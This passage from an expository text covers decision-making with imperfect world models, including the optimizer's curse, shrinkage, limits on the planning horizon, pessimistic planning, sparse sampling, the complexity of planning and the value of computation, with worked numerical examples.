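Frigg and colleagues propose that the Freshman stop treating his model's output as probabilities. In the simplest version, he sets a minimum probability and never offers odds that imply a lower one. With a minimum of 0.05, only two of the nine gamblers still make money from the casino. With 0.1, one does, and with 0.2, none do.

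The protection is expensive for customers. With a minimum of 0.2, the casino never pays more than five times the stake. Someone who picked one of the 32 bins at random would win one time in 32 and lose at least 84% of each stake on average. Frigg and colleagues compare the casino to a cooperative insurer, which wants to charge as little as it can without going bankrupt. They describe the method as tentative.

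The minimum applies both to an event and to its not happening, so the two numbers can add up to more than 1. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.95, the casino uses 0.95 for the event and the minimum of 0.2 for its not happening. A planner can take this to mean that the probability of the event is between 0.80 and 0.95.

A range is enough for a decision when every value in it favours the same action, as with the skilled tosser's coin. If the ticket costs 0.30 and its chance of winning is between 0.25 and 0.40, the agent needs a further rule, and Frigg and colleagues leave open which one. A cautious agent would use the lowest value and refuse the ticket, which protects it from a bad model but also makes it turn down many good bets. The agent could instead try to narrow the range, for instance by measuring the model's errors near the states that decide whether the ticket wins.

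## Choosing among plans when the model has errors

The apprentice with the slightly wrong fish-pond equation still valued the ticket almost correctly. An agent that uses such a model to value a single plan is about as likely to underestimate it as to overestimate it. If the agent values many plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will usually be too high, because a plan can rank first either by being good or by having a large error in its favour.

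Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose an agent compares ten plans that are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 1.54 on average. With 100 plans it is 2.51, and with a million it is 4.86, although the model's errors are no larger.

Choosing among these plans does no harm, because they are all worth the same. The agent loses only if it gives up something worth 1 for a plan that looks worth 1.54. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) therefore distinguishes how far the chosen option's true value falls below its estimate from how far the best option's true value falls below that same estimate. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the agent's loss from choosing the wrong option.

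The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If three options have true values one standard deviation of error apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original simulation had a mistake that gave the first disappointment as 0.22.

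A wider search can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose the agent has a familiar plan that it knows is worth 0.5, and it adds 100 untested plans that are worth 0 but whose estimated values have the same errors as before. At least one of them will almost certainly look better than 0.5, so the agent will pick an untested plan and get 0 instead of 0.5. Estimates for unusual plans often have errors like these, because the plans lead to states that the model's data hardly cover.

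Errors that the plans share do less damage than independent ones. If the model overstates every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays correct. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, the best-looking of ten worthless plans appears to be worth 0.77, half as much as with independent errors.

The bias builds up when a plan includes later choices. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes an agent that will face one of many situations and then choose between two options. If both options are always worth 0, the better-looking one seems worth 0.56 on average. Averaging over the situations doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate is too high in each. If a plan has ten such choices in a row, the agent will overvalue it by 5.6.

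### Shrinking the estimates

An agent can correct for the curse by combining each estimate with what it knew about such plans beforehand. Suppose the true values of similar plans have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ. If both are bell-shaped, the best guess at a plan's true value is

estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are both 1, the agent should halve every estimate. The highest of ten estimates then averages 2.18, and the true value of the plan with that estimate averages half of that, 1.09. If all plans are worth 0, τ is 0 and the formula shrinks every estimate to 0.

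The correction doesn't depend on how many plans the agent compared. Plans with an estimate of 2.18 have an average true value of 1.09, whether or not they had the highest estimate in their group.

The agent may not know τ, but it can estimate τ from the plans. If the estimates have a variance of 2 and their errors have a variance of 1, the true values have a variance of about 1. According to the blog post, Smith and Winkler used a method of this kind, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to the experiments in which companies compare versions of a product. Companies often overestimate the effects of the versions they select for launch.

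When all the errors are the same size, shrinking the estimates keeps the ranking of plans and can change only whether the best plan beats a sure alternative. When the errors differ in size, shrinking can also change the ranking. With τ at 1, an estimate of 2 with an error of 1 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2, so the second plan now ranks higher.

The result depends on the accuracy of the prior. If the agent thought τ was 2 when it was 1, it would multiply its estimates by 0.8 and value the best of ten plans at 1.74, still well above the true expected value of 1.09.

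### How one-step errors add up

The error in a plan's value also depends on how far ahead the plan reaches. The simulation lemma, from a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, gives an upper limit on this error. Let d be the model's one-step error, the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability that the next state falls in any given set. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model has the rewards right.

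At each step, the model's next state differs from the real one with a probability of at most d. One wrong state can change every later payoff by at most 1. Over H steps, the possible damage is d × (H − 1) from the first step, d × (H − 2) from the second, and so on. The total error is therefore at most

d × H(H − 1)/2

which is the form that Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use in *Dual-Frontier*.

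Suppose a machine produces a reward of 1 each day until it breaks. One setting never breaks it, and the other has a 1% chance of breaking it each day. The model has the two settings reversed, so d is 0.01 and the agent chooses the risky one.

| Planning horizon | Largest possible error in a plan's value | Average loss from the wrong setting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 days | 12.3 | 10.5 |
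| 100 days | 49.5 | 36.6 |

Over ten days the mistake costs about 4% of the payoff, and over a hundred days it costs more than a third.

The lemma bounds the worst-case error, and for a chaotic system that bound may be too loose to be useful. The wrong pond equation predicts slightly different populations from the true one, so d is 1 and the lemma doesn't rule out any error. Yet the wrong equation overestimated the ticket's value by only 0.002. Zhu and colleagues prove that a model can have a one-step error of 1 and still give the exact value of every plan. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. An agent should therefore measure d for the coarse quantities that its payoff depends on, and compare the resulting error with the gap between its plans' values.

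### Planning less far ahead with a worse model

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), Nan Jiang and colleagues were the first to isolate the link between a model's accuracy and the best planning horizon, in 2015. They showed that an agent with little data should plan over a shorter horizon, even if it cares about later outcomes. A planner that looks far ahead in a poor model can find shortcuts that exist only in the model.

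To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the agent knows that plan A beats plan B by 1 over the next five steps. The difference between them after that has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| What the agent does about the later steps | How often it picks the worse plan |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 16% |
| Adds an estimate with an error of 5 | 41% |
| Adds an estimate with an error of 0.5 | 10% |

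The shrinkage formula explains the pattern. The agent should multiply the poor model's estimate of the later difference by 0.04 and the good model's by 0.8. Stopping after five steps is equivalent to multiplying both estimates by 0, which is nearly right for the poor model but discards useful information from the good one.

A short horizon also causes mistakes, because the agent ignores any reward that comes later. An agent that plans five steps ahead will never plant a tree that takes ten steps to bear fruit, even if it is sure the tree will grow.

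### What a planning model has to get right

Some models predict only the average next state, which is much easier to learn than a full set of probabilities. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) proves that planning with such a model gives the same result as planning with the full probabilities if the value of a state is a weighted sum of the quantities the model predicts. The average of a weighted sum equals the same weighted sum of the averages, so the average next state is enough to calculate the expected value.

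Averages can mislead when value isn't a weighted sum of the quantities being averaged. Suppose a route needs two bridges, each open half the time but never both at once. An agent whose model gives only the averages, one half for each bridge, can't distinguish this from bridges that open independently, which would make the route usable a quarter of the time. In a similar example, Wan and colleagues add a third quantity that is 1 when both events happen and 0 otherwise. For the bridges, its average is 0, so the agent can tell that the route never works.

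The model that predicts the averages may still need to be complicated. In a two-state example, Wan and colleagues planned with the best linear model, which predicts the next averages as a weighted sum of the current quantities. The resulting value function had a weight of 0.95, compared with 8.89 from real data. They recommend non-linear models for this reason.

For the logistic map, whether averages are enough depends on which quantities the agent tracks. The average of x one step ahead depends on the current averages of x and x². Two steps ahead, it depends on the averages of powers up to x⁴, and sixty steps ahead, on powers of x up to about the quintillionth. But if the agent tracks only whether x is above or below 0.75, it can value the ticket at any step from one number, the current probability that x is above 0.75.

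This two-label model is an example of value equivalence, a principle that Christopher Grimm and colleagues set out in 2020. An agent values an action by adding the immediate payoff to the average value of the next state. A model is value equivalent to the real system if this sum is the same in both for every policy and every way of valuing states that the agent will use, even if the model is wrong about everything else. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

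MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2020, is the best-known early program built this way. It played Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by planning with a learned model. DeepMind trained the model to predict payoffs, position values and which moves to choose, but not to reproduce the board or the screen.

A model like this is built for the payoffs its designers had in mind, so an agent whose goals may change needs a model that covers more of the system.

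### Plans that the model ranks the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if some policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real system. The paper adapts this definition from work on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed measure of its goal while doing worse at the goal itself.

Its main theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that includes all small adjustments to the action probabilities of at least one policy. Unless the model and the real system rank all these policies identically, or all the policies have the same value in the model or in the real system, the set contains two policies where the one with the higher value in the model has the lower value in the real system.

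The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be the same. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title. If two rankings differ at all, either some pair is reversed or one ranking has a tie where the other has a winner. The theorem shows that the differences can't all be ties. It doesn't show that a planner will choose from a reversed pair, or that the reversal makes the outcome much worse. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

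The paper's second theorem is more useful to a planner because it limits the size of the reversals. Suppose the agent can tolerate a reversal of up to g, where each step pays between 0 and 1. For both rankings to favour different policies by more than g, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2g, so at least one error must exceed g. A sharp version of the simulation lemma then gives the longest safe horizon:

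½ × (1 + g + √((1 − g)² + 4g/d))

The horizon here is the effective horizon of an agent that gives later payoffs less weight. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the effective horizon is ten steps. A simpler, more conservative rule is to keep the horizon below √(g/d). With a one-step error d of 0.01 and a tolerance g of 1, the exact formula allows 11 steps and the simpler rule allows 10. Planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

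The paper proves, with an example much like the machine with swapped settings, that d alone cannot give a better guarantee. But d is a poor predictor of the largest reversal a particular model will produce. In a three-state example with an effective horizon of ten, a model with a one-step error of 0.81 produced a largest reversal of 0.66, while another with a smaller error of 0.64 produced a largest reversal of 4.35.

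### Checking one decision at a time

Zhu and colleagues ask when an agent should trust its model for a particular decision. When a plan turns out badly, either errors in the model caused the failure or the agent made poor use of a good model. They prove that watching more of the same behaviour may never reveal which, because the answer can depend entirely on actions the agent hasn't tried. In their construction, no method can tell the two extreme cases apart better than chance.

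One rule is to keep a known reference plan unless an alternative's predicted advantage exceeds the sum of two margins, one for the model's error and one for the error in estimating the advantage. With a one-step error of 0.01, the simulation lemma gives a model margin of 0.9 for comparing two ten-step plans and 3.8 for two twenty-step plans. A predicted advantage of 2 could therefore justify switching between the ten-step plans but not between the twenty-step plans. If a promising alternative falls short of the required advantage, the agent should test the model's predictions about it before deciding.

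In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, this rule cut harmful uses of the model from 5.1% of 11,520 cases to 0.3%. The evidence needed grew with the inverse square of the true advantage, as does the number of simulation runs needed.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on language models that had to call software tools. A second language model proposed changes to each call and predicted their consequences. The table shows average success over three sets of tasks.

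| What happened to the proposed changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored them | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| The agent accepted them all | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| The agent used the best competing rule | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| The agent used the Dual-Frontier rule | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Accepting every proposed change worked worse than having no world model. The proposals were the same under every acceptance rule, so the gain came entirely from choosing which to accept.

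The guarantee is weaker when nobody can measure the model's one-step error. Zhu and colleagues then set the margin from the model's errors on past decisions, which works if new decisions resemble the old ones. If a planner searches thousands of plans and submits only the most promising, the submitted plans are atypical, so the optimizer's curse can return.

### How accurate a capable agent's model must be

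An agent that can pursue a wide enough range of long goals cannot avoid all these problems by learning good behaviour directly, without a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this by showing that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out the approximate probabilities of its environment from them.

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often a worn switch works. We tell the agent to try the switch 20 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, "at most 6 successes" or "more than 6". A capable agent picks the more likely goal. We then vary the threshold to find where the agent's choice changes. That threshold divided by 20 is roughly the probability that the switch works.

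Suppose an agent can handle goals with up to n sub-goals in sequence, and its success rate is at least 1 − f times the best possible. If the true probability of a transition is p, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)))

With 101 sub-goals and f at 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with a probability of 0.5 and at most 0.0047 for one with a probability of 0.001. The second bound is nearly five times the probability itself, so such an agent might know nothing useful about rare events, including the disasters a planner most needs to avoid.

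The guaranteed accuracy is also low compared with what long plans require. The simulation lemma guarantees the value of a 100-step plan to within 1 only if the one-step error is at most about 0.0002. Even for an agent that always achieves the best possible success rate, the formula guarantees an error that small only at around 12 million sub-goals. Real agents may know far more than the theorem guarantees.

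Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no world model.

The theorem assumes the agent observes the full state, never acts at random, and operates in a finite environment whose rules don't change. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the first two assumptions for agents that succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough to recover the probabilities. The error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

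The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. After its first choice, the best it can do is move at random until the required events have happened. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on the bets on average, but stresses that an agent need not learn distinctions its tasks never test. For example, an agent trained on ordinary years may model them very well without having any model of a flood.

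These results concern probabilities, so they don't require an agent to predict a chaotic system exactly. They show that an agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

A pessimistic agent judges each plan by how it would turn out under the worst model the agent considers plausible. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then finds each policy's lowest expected value under those models and picks the policy for which that value is highest.

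Suppose an agent gives three models probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new plan is worth 10, 8 and 0 under these models, and the familiar plan is worth 5 under all of them. The new plan has an expected value of 8.4. An agent that rates plans by their worst value across models covering 95% of its belief has to include the third model, so it rates the new plan at 0 and keeps the familiar one. If the probabilities are right, it gives up 3.4 on average. An agent that covers only 80% leaves out the third model, rates the new plan at 8 and switches to it.

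The loss can be permanent, because an agent that never tries the new plan never learns that the third model is wrong. Cohen and Hutter let their agent hand some decisions to a mentor, such as a human, and learn from the results. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become vanishingly rare. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought to forbid that event.

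These results apply to an idealised agent that no computer could run in general. They also assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers. If every model has the same structural error, even the most pessimistic one may be too optimistic.

Practical methods are usually less extreme. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, a 2020 method that treats any transition the model is very unsure of as a dead end. An agent can also subtract a fixed multiple of each estimate's uncertainty from that estimate, but this stops working if the agent compares enough plans. In the earlier example, the familiar plan was worth 0.5 and the untested ones were worth nothing. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the highest estimate among 100 untested plans to about 0.5, roughly equal to the familiar plan's value, but the highest among a million is still 2.86.

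Too much pessimism can be worse than none. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Chris Gaskett, which found that planning for the worst possible outcome at every step did more harm than good. In one of the three sets of tool-use tasks, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 69% of the time without the world model and 42% with a pessimistic rule for accepting its proposals. On the other two sets, the pessimistic rule did better than ignoring the world model.

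Where failures do little harm, an agent may do better with the opposite policy. R-Max, a learning method from 2002, directs the agent towards the parts of the system it knows least about. Visiting them either earns a high payoff or corrects the model.

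## Deciding how much computation an estimate deserves

Errors in a model limit how far ahead an agent should plan, but limited computation can shorten that horizon further. About a thousand rollouts are enough to value the logistic-map ticket, because the buyer makes only one choice. Longer plans usually include later choices that depend on what has happened by then, so to value its first action, the agent has to work out what it would do in each situation that might follow.

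For a small system, it can use a table that lists the probability of every next state for each state and action. No such table is possible for a system as large as the atmosphere. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that an agent can choose well without one. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a payoff and a randomly drawn next state. Their algorithm has five steps:

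1. From the current state, the agent simulates each of its k actions C times, which gives it kC possible next states.
2. From each of those states, it again simulates every action C times. It continues until it has looked H steps ahead.
3. It gives the states at the end a value of zero, or a rough estimate if it has one.
4. It works backwards, giving each state the value of its best action.
5. It takes the action that looks best in the current state, observes what really happens, and starts again.

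*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula for the value of an action in step 4:

Q_d(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V_{d−1} over the C sampled next states)

Here Q_d is the value of action a in state s with d steps left, r is the immediate payoff, and V_{d−1} is the value of a next state with d−1 steps left. The discount factor γ is the weight of a payoff one step later relative to the same payoff now.

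Ten samples can give a fair estimate of the average payoff, even though they give very little information about the probability of each next state. The standard error of that estimate doesn't depend on the number of possible states.

The computation needed grows very quickly with the number of steps. With 2 actions and 10 samples of each, every state leads to 20 more, so looking 10 steps ahead takes 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, simulated transitions. At a million transitions a second, this would take about four months. An eleventh step would increase the time to nearly seven years.

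Ten samples are also far too few for the proof to apply. Suppose each payoff is at most 1 and γ is 0.9, so no policy can be worth more than 10. To guarantee a result within 1 of the best possible, the formulas that Kearns and colleagues give require 79 steps and about 55 billion samples of each action. The number of transitions would have more than 870 digits. The guarantee takes this much computation partly because the proof requires every estimate in the tree to be accurate, which an agent seldom needs in practice.

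No other algorithm can avoid, in every case, computation that grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. Kearns and colleagues show this with a path that forks in two at every step and has a prize at one randomly chosen end. The agent can use the simulator to find the prize only by trying the ends, and it has to try a large share of them. After 50 forks there are about 10¹⁵ ends, although the system involves neither chance nor chaos.

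Agents can often reduce the computation an estimate takes. Kearns and colleagues suggest merging identical states and taking fewer samples at later steps, which in one scheme cuts the running time to its square root. Another common method, Monte Carlo tree search, runs more simulations on the branches that have looked best so far. *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022) describes sparse sampling as slow in practice, but says tree search is much slower in the worst case, where the number of simulations is an exponential of an exponential, repeated many times over.

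### Sharing simulated futures

A search tree grows exponentially with depth because each branch has its own future. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) instead draws one set of possible states for each future step, and all branches share it. To value an action, the agent averages over all the states in the next step's set. It weights them by importance sampling, as it would for rare outcomes, so that the average reflects where this action is likely to lead.

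With 1,000 states in each set and 2 actions, the method needs 2 million weights per step, or about 40 million to look twenty steps ahead. A tree with 10 samples of each action would need 10²⁶ transitions to look that far. In simulated control tasks, the method either performed nearly optimally or did much better than tree-based planners over long horizons.

Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that the computation required grows only polynomially with the planning horizon under certain conditions. The main one is that the shared states overlap enough with the states each action is likely to lead to. The forking path doesn't meet this condition, because its branches lead to different places and never rejoin.

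A chaotic system with very little noise may also be difficult. If an action leads to a narrow set of states, the method blurs that set slightly so that it overlaps with the shared one. This does little harm if nearby states have similar values, but in a chaotic system they may not.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

Sparse sampling assumes that the agent observes the exact state after every action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) compared this case with two others in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. An agent that sees the full state and has the table of probabilities can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the table. The problem is NP-complete if the agent sees nothing, and PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still, if it sees part of the state. No known algorithm for either problem avoids exponential growth in every case,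 and most computer scientists think none exists.

Planning with partial observations is harder than planning with none because the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, whereas an agent that sees nothing only has to choose one sequence of actions. With two possible readings at each step, there are about 10¹⁵ possible histories after 50 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that even with unlimited time to prepare, an agent probably couldn't carry out the best policy with quick calculations.

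According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, efficient algorithms are unlikely to guarantee even a policy within a fixed factor, or a fixed amount, of the best one. But Kearns and colleagues found that an agent that compares only policies in a sufficiently simple class, such as those with limited memory, can pick a nearly best policy from that class in time that doesn't depend on the number of states.

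If the plan has no fixed length, the planning problem can be undecidable, meaning no program answers it correctly in every case. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves this for the question of whether any plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. A program could try all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on. It would eventually find a good plan if one existed, but otherwise it might search forever. The proof needs both an unlimited horizon and an agent with only probabilistic information about the state.

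Some planning questions are undecidable even for tiny systems. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2025) constructs a system with seven states, a handful of actions and fixed rules. An agent that never sees the state wants to know whether some sequence of actions gives it more than a one-in-seven chance of ending in a target state. No program can answer this for every set of starting probabilities.

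That question depends on extremely small differences in probability. In Rote's system, any long sequence of actions leaves all seven states almost equally likely, so the chance of reaching the target approaches one in seven. An agent that ignored differences below one in a million would need to check only a finite number of sequences. But rounding doesn't always help, because Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximate versions of the planning problem.

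Discounting later payoffs helps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and payoffs of at most 1, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.0003 to a plan's value. An agent that tolerates an error of that size can ignore those later steps, which makes the problem decidable, although solving it may still take far too long.

### Working out the present from the evidence

An agent may have to infer the current state from observations before it can simulate the future. Statisticians often represent such problems as a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each variable for every combination of values of the variables that directly affect it. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) describes a 1993 proof by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby that even approximating a variable's probability, given some evidence, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete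 problem. Random sampling would not make the problem easy either, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong.

The proof uses the fact that a network can represent a logic puzzle. Suppose 50 switches are each on or off at random, and an alarm rings only if their settings satisfy a long list of rules. The agent hears the alarm and wants to know whether the first switch is on. It could simulate random settings and keep those that ring the alarm, but if only one of the roughly 10¹⁵ combinations does, the agent will almost never find it.

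This result doesn't rule out ordinary ensemble forecasts. You can estimate an event's probability to within a fixed margin, with the usual standard error, by running the network forward many times and counting how often the event occurs. The difficulty comes from conditioning on evidence that few simulations would reproduce.

The hardness result also depends on near-certainties. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby state that it holds for networks whose conditional probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero. They found an efficient randomized algorithm for networks without such extremes. Huggins explains that the algorithm requires a limit on the factor by which changing a variable's direct causes can change the probability of any of its values. The alarm doesn't meet this condition, because it always rings for some switch settings and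 never rings for others. If each switch affected the alarm only slightly, many different settings could ring it, and random samples would be informative.

### How common are the hard cases?

A worst-case theorem shows that every general method struggles with some problems, but not that those problems are common or that an agent will meet one. For example, in *How to lose at Monte Carlo*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2019) recall their earlier finding about the logistic map, ax(1 − x), and its attractor, the set of states where it ends up. For almost every multiplier a, the time needed to compute the attractor grows only polynomially with the accuracy required, although some multipliers make it arbitrarily hard to compute.

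Unlike the forking path, real planning problems usually contain hints about which options are worth considering. A road that heads towards the airport is more likely to reach it, so a driver planning a route there doesn't have to consider every road in the country.

But an agent can't assume that typical cases are easy. People design ciphers and pseudorandom generators so that nearly every case is hard, and an opponent can choose a hard problem. An agent could double its computation and check whether its choice changes. A different choice would show that the first search was too short, but the same choice would be only weak evidence that it was long enough, because on the forking path the choice stays the same until the search finds the prize.

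### Noise can make averages computable

Rojas and Yampolsky also found values of the multiplier a for which no program can compute the long-run distribution, even if it can read any number of digits of a. Almost every starting point still leads to the same distribution, and so to the same long-run averages, as in the ticket's map.

Rojas and Yampolsky choose a so that the sequence starting from 0.5 spends longer and longer near certain repeating cycles. The share of time near each cycle depends on digits further and further along in a. Any program must give its answer after reading a finite number of digits, and another multiplier with the same first digits can have quite different averages. They adjust a to make one program after another fail, and so obtain a value whose averages no program can compute. Such values are rare, and a = 4, the ticket's multiplier, isn't one of them. They suggest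 that such values may be common in systems with more variables.

A little noise removes the problem. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) studied systems with a bounded range of states and a small random disturbance after every step. They proved that for almost every size of disturbance, a program can compute all the basic long-run distributions, those that aren't mixtures of others.

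Noise helps because it spreads each state over a small region. Every long-run distribution therefore covers at least a region of that size, and only a finite number of separate regions that large fit into a bounded space. A program can find them with a sufficiently fine grid. Each region has only one long-run distribution, which the program can identify by ruling out every other candidate.

Without noise, a system can store unlimited information in ever finer digits of its state and use it like computer memory. Predicting its long-run behaviour can then be as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do in general. Noise erases the finest digits and so limits the system's memory.

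For a noisy system with a single long-run distribution, Braverman and colleagues also give a practical method for computing that distribution. The method divides the states into small cells and calculates the chance of moving from each cell to every other in one step. It then finds the distribution over the cells that another step would leave unchanged. The running time grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. If the noise is bell-shaped and the rule is simple enough, each extra digit of accuracy adds only modest work. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) shows that the calculation can also be done with very little memory.

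Thermal motion disturbs every physical system, so a planner is unlikely to encounter uncomputable averages in practice. Braverman and colleagues mention one exception, a computer, which is robust because it can correct small errors and keep adding memory without limit.

An average can be computable in principle and still take too much memory or time. A grid for the atmosphere, for example, would have far too many cells to store. Rollouts don't need a grid, but they may take very long to reach a second regime if noise seldom moves the system between regimes.

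### What further thinking is worth

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice from doing it. The agent should compute only if this value is greater than the value of the resources used, so it doesn't need the most accurate estimate it can produce. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) compares this to Ronald Howard's theory of how much information is worth, except that the information comes from the agent's own thinking.

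Suppose a farmer can plant her usual crop or a new one. Her uncertainty about the difference in profit is bell-shaped, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $100. She can simulate a season for one cent, but because the weather varies, each simulated difference has an error with a standard deviation of $1,000.

After n runs, she will plant the new crop if her best estimate of the difference is above zero. Before she starts, that estimate has a standard deviation of $100 × √(n/(n + 100)), where the 100 under the root is (1,000/100)². The option to choose whichever crop looks better is worth about 0.4 times this standard deviation.

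| Runs | Expected gain from a better choice | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $12.03 | $0.10 | $11.93 |
| 100 | $28.21 | $1.00 | $27.21 |
| 370 | $35.40 | $3.70 | $31.70 |
| 1,000 | $38.04 | $10.00 | $28.04 |
| 10,000 | $39.70 | $100.00 | −$60.30 |

The farmer does best with about 370 runs. She will still plant the less profitable crop about 15% of the time, mostly when the two crops are nearly equal in profit and the mistake costs little. Even perfect knowledge of the difference in profit would be worth only $39.89.

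Further computation is worth much less if one option is already well ahead. If the farmer expected the usual crop to earn $300 more, with the same uncertainty, perfect knowledge would be worth about four cents. If 100 farms faced the same choice and could share the results, about 4,400 runs would be worthwhile instead of 370.

An agent that values one run at a time can stop too soon. Suppose the usual crop is ahead by $100. A single noisy run almost certainly can't change the farmer's mind, so it is worth practically nothing. But 250 runs would improve her choice by about $4.90 on average and cost $2.50. Sezener criticises earlier measures for ignoring later computations in this way, and proposes one measure for an agent that is about to stop and another for an agent that can continue indefinitely. Search methods based on these measures did about as well as the best alternative or better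 in two test environments, including the board game peg solitaire.

### Deciding from one sample

People often seem to decide as if they had imagined only one or two possible outcomes. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in *One and Done?* (2014) that this can be the best policy for someone with many decisions to make and limited time, because each decision is a little worse but the person can make more of them.

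A simple bet shows how small the loss can be. The agent chooses one of two outcomes and wins 1 if it is right. The chance of the first outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent knew this chance, it would win 75% of its bets. If it runs one simulation and bets on the simulated outcome, it wins 67%. With three simulations it wins 70%, and with five it wins 71%.

If the agent can keep finding new bets, it should maximise its winnings per hour. If placing a bet takes less than three times as long as a simulation, the agent should guess without simulating. One simulation is better than three unless placing a bet takes more than 39 times as long as a simulation. These limits depend on the payoffs. If a wrong bet loses 1, guessing earns nothing on average, and three simulations are better than one when placing a bet takes more than nine times as long as a simulation.

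One sample is a poor basis for decisions about rare, serious losses. The city in the earlier example can spend $50,000 to prevent $1 million of harm from a heatwave that has an 8% chance of occurring. If it ran one simulation and prepared only when that run showed a heatwave, it would usually do nothing. Its expected loss would be $77,600, which is $27,600 more than if it always prepared. The city also faces this decision only occasionally, so the time it saves by running only one simulation is worth little in comparison.

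### Judging the program instead of each decision

Calculating the value of further thinking takes computation, and so does deciding whether that calculation is worthwhile. Sezener cites a proof that, for a general class of problems, choosing the best computations is harder than making the original decision. An agent that tried to plan its thinking perfectly could therefore do worse than one that didn't plan it at all. Simple rules can still help. Sezener describes earlier work that improved a standard tree search by estimating the value of information only for the first action in each simulation.

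Russell and Subramanian avoid part of this regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by judging the agent's whole program. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on its machine would do better on average in its environment. A chess program that stops after a fixed number of simulations may be bounded-optimal even if a longer search would have improved some of its moves. A program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long is not.

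The designer chooses the rule for when to stop thinking, so the agent doesn't have to prove that each decision to stop is correct. To choose the rule, the designer has to search through possible programs and know what situations the agent will face. But the designer does this work once, and the agent can use the program for thousands of decisions. Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best program efficiently for a simple class of machines, using automated mail sorting as an example.

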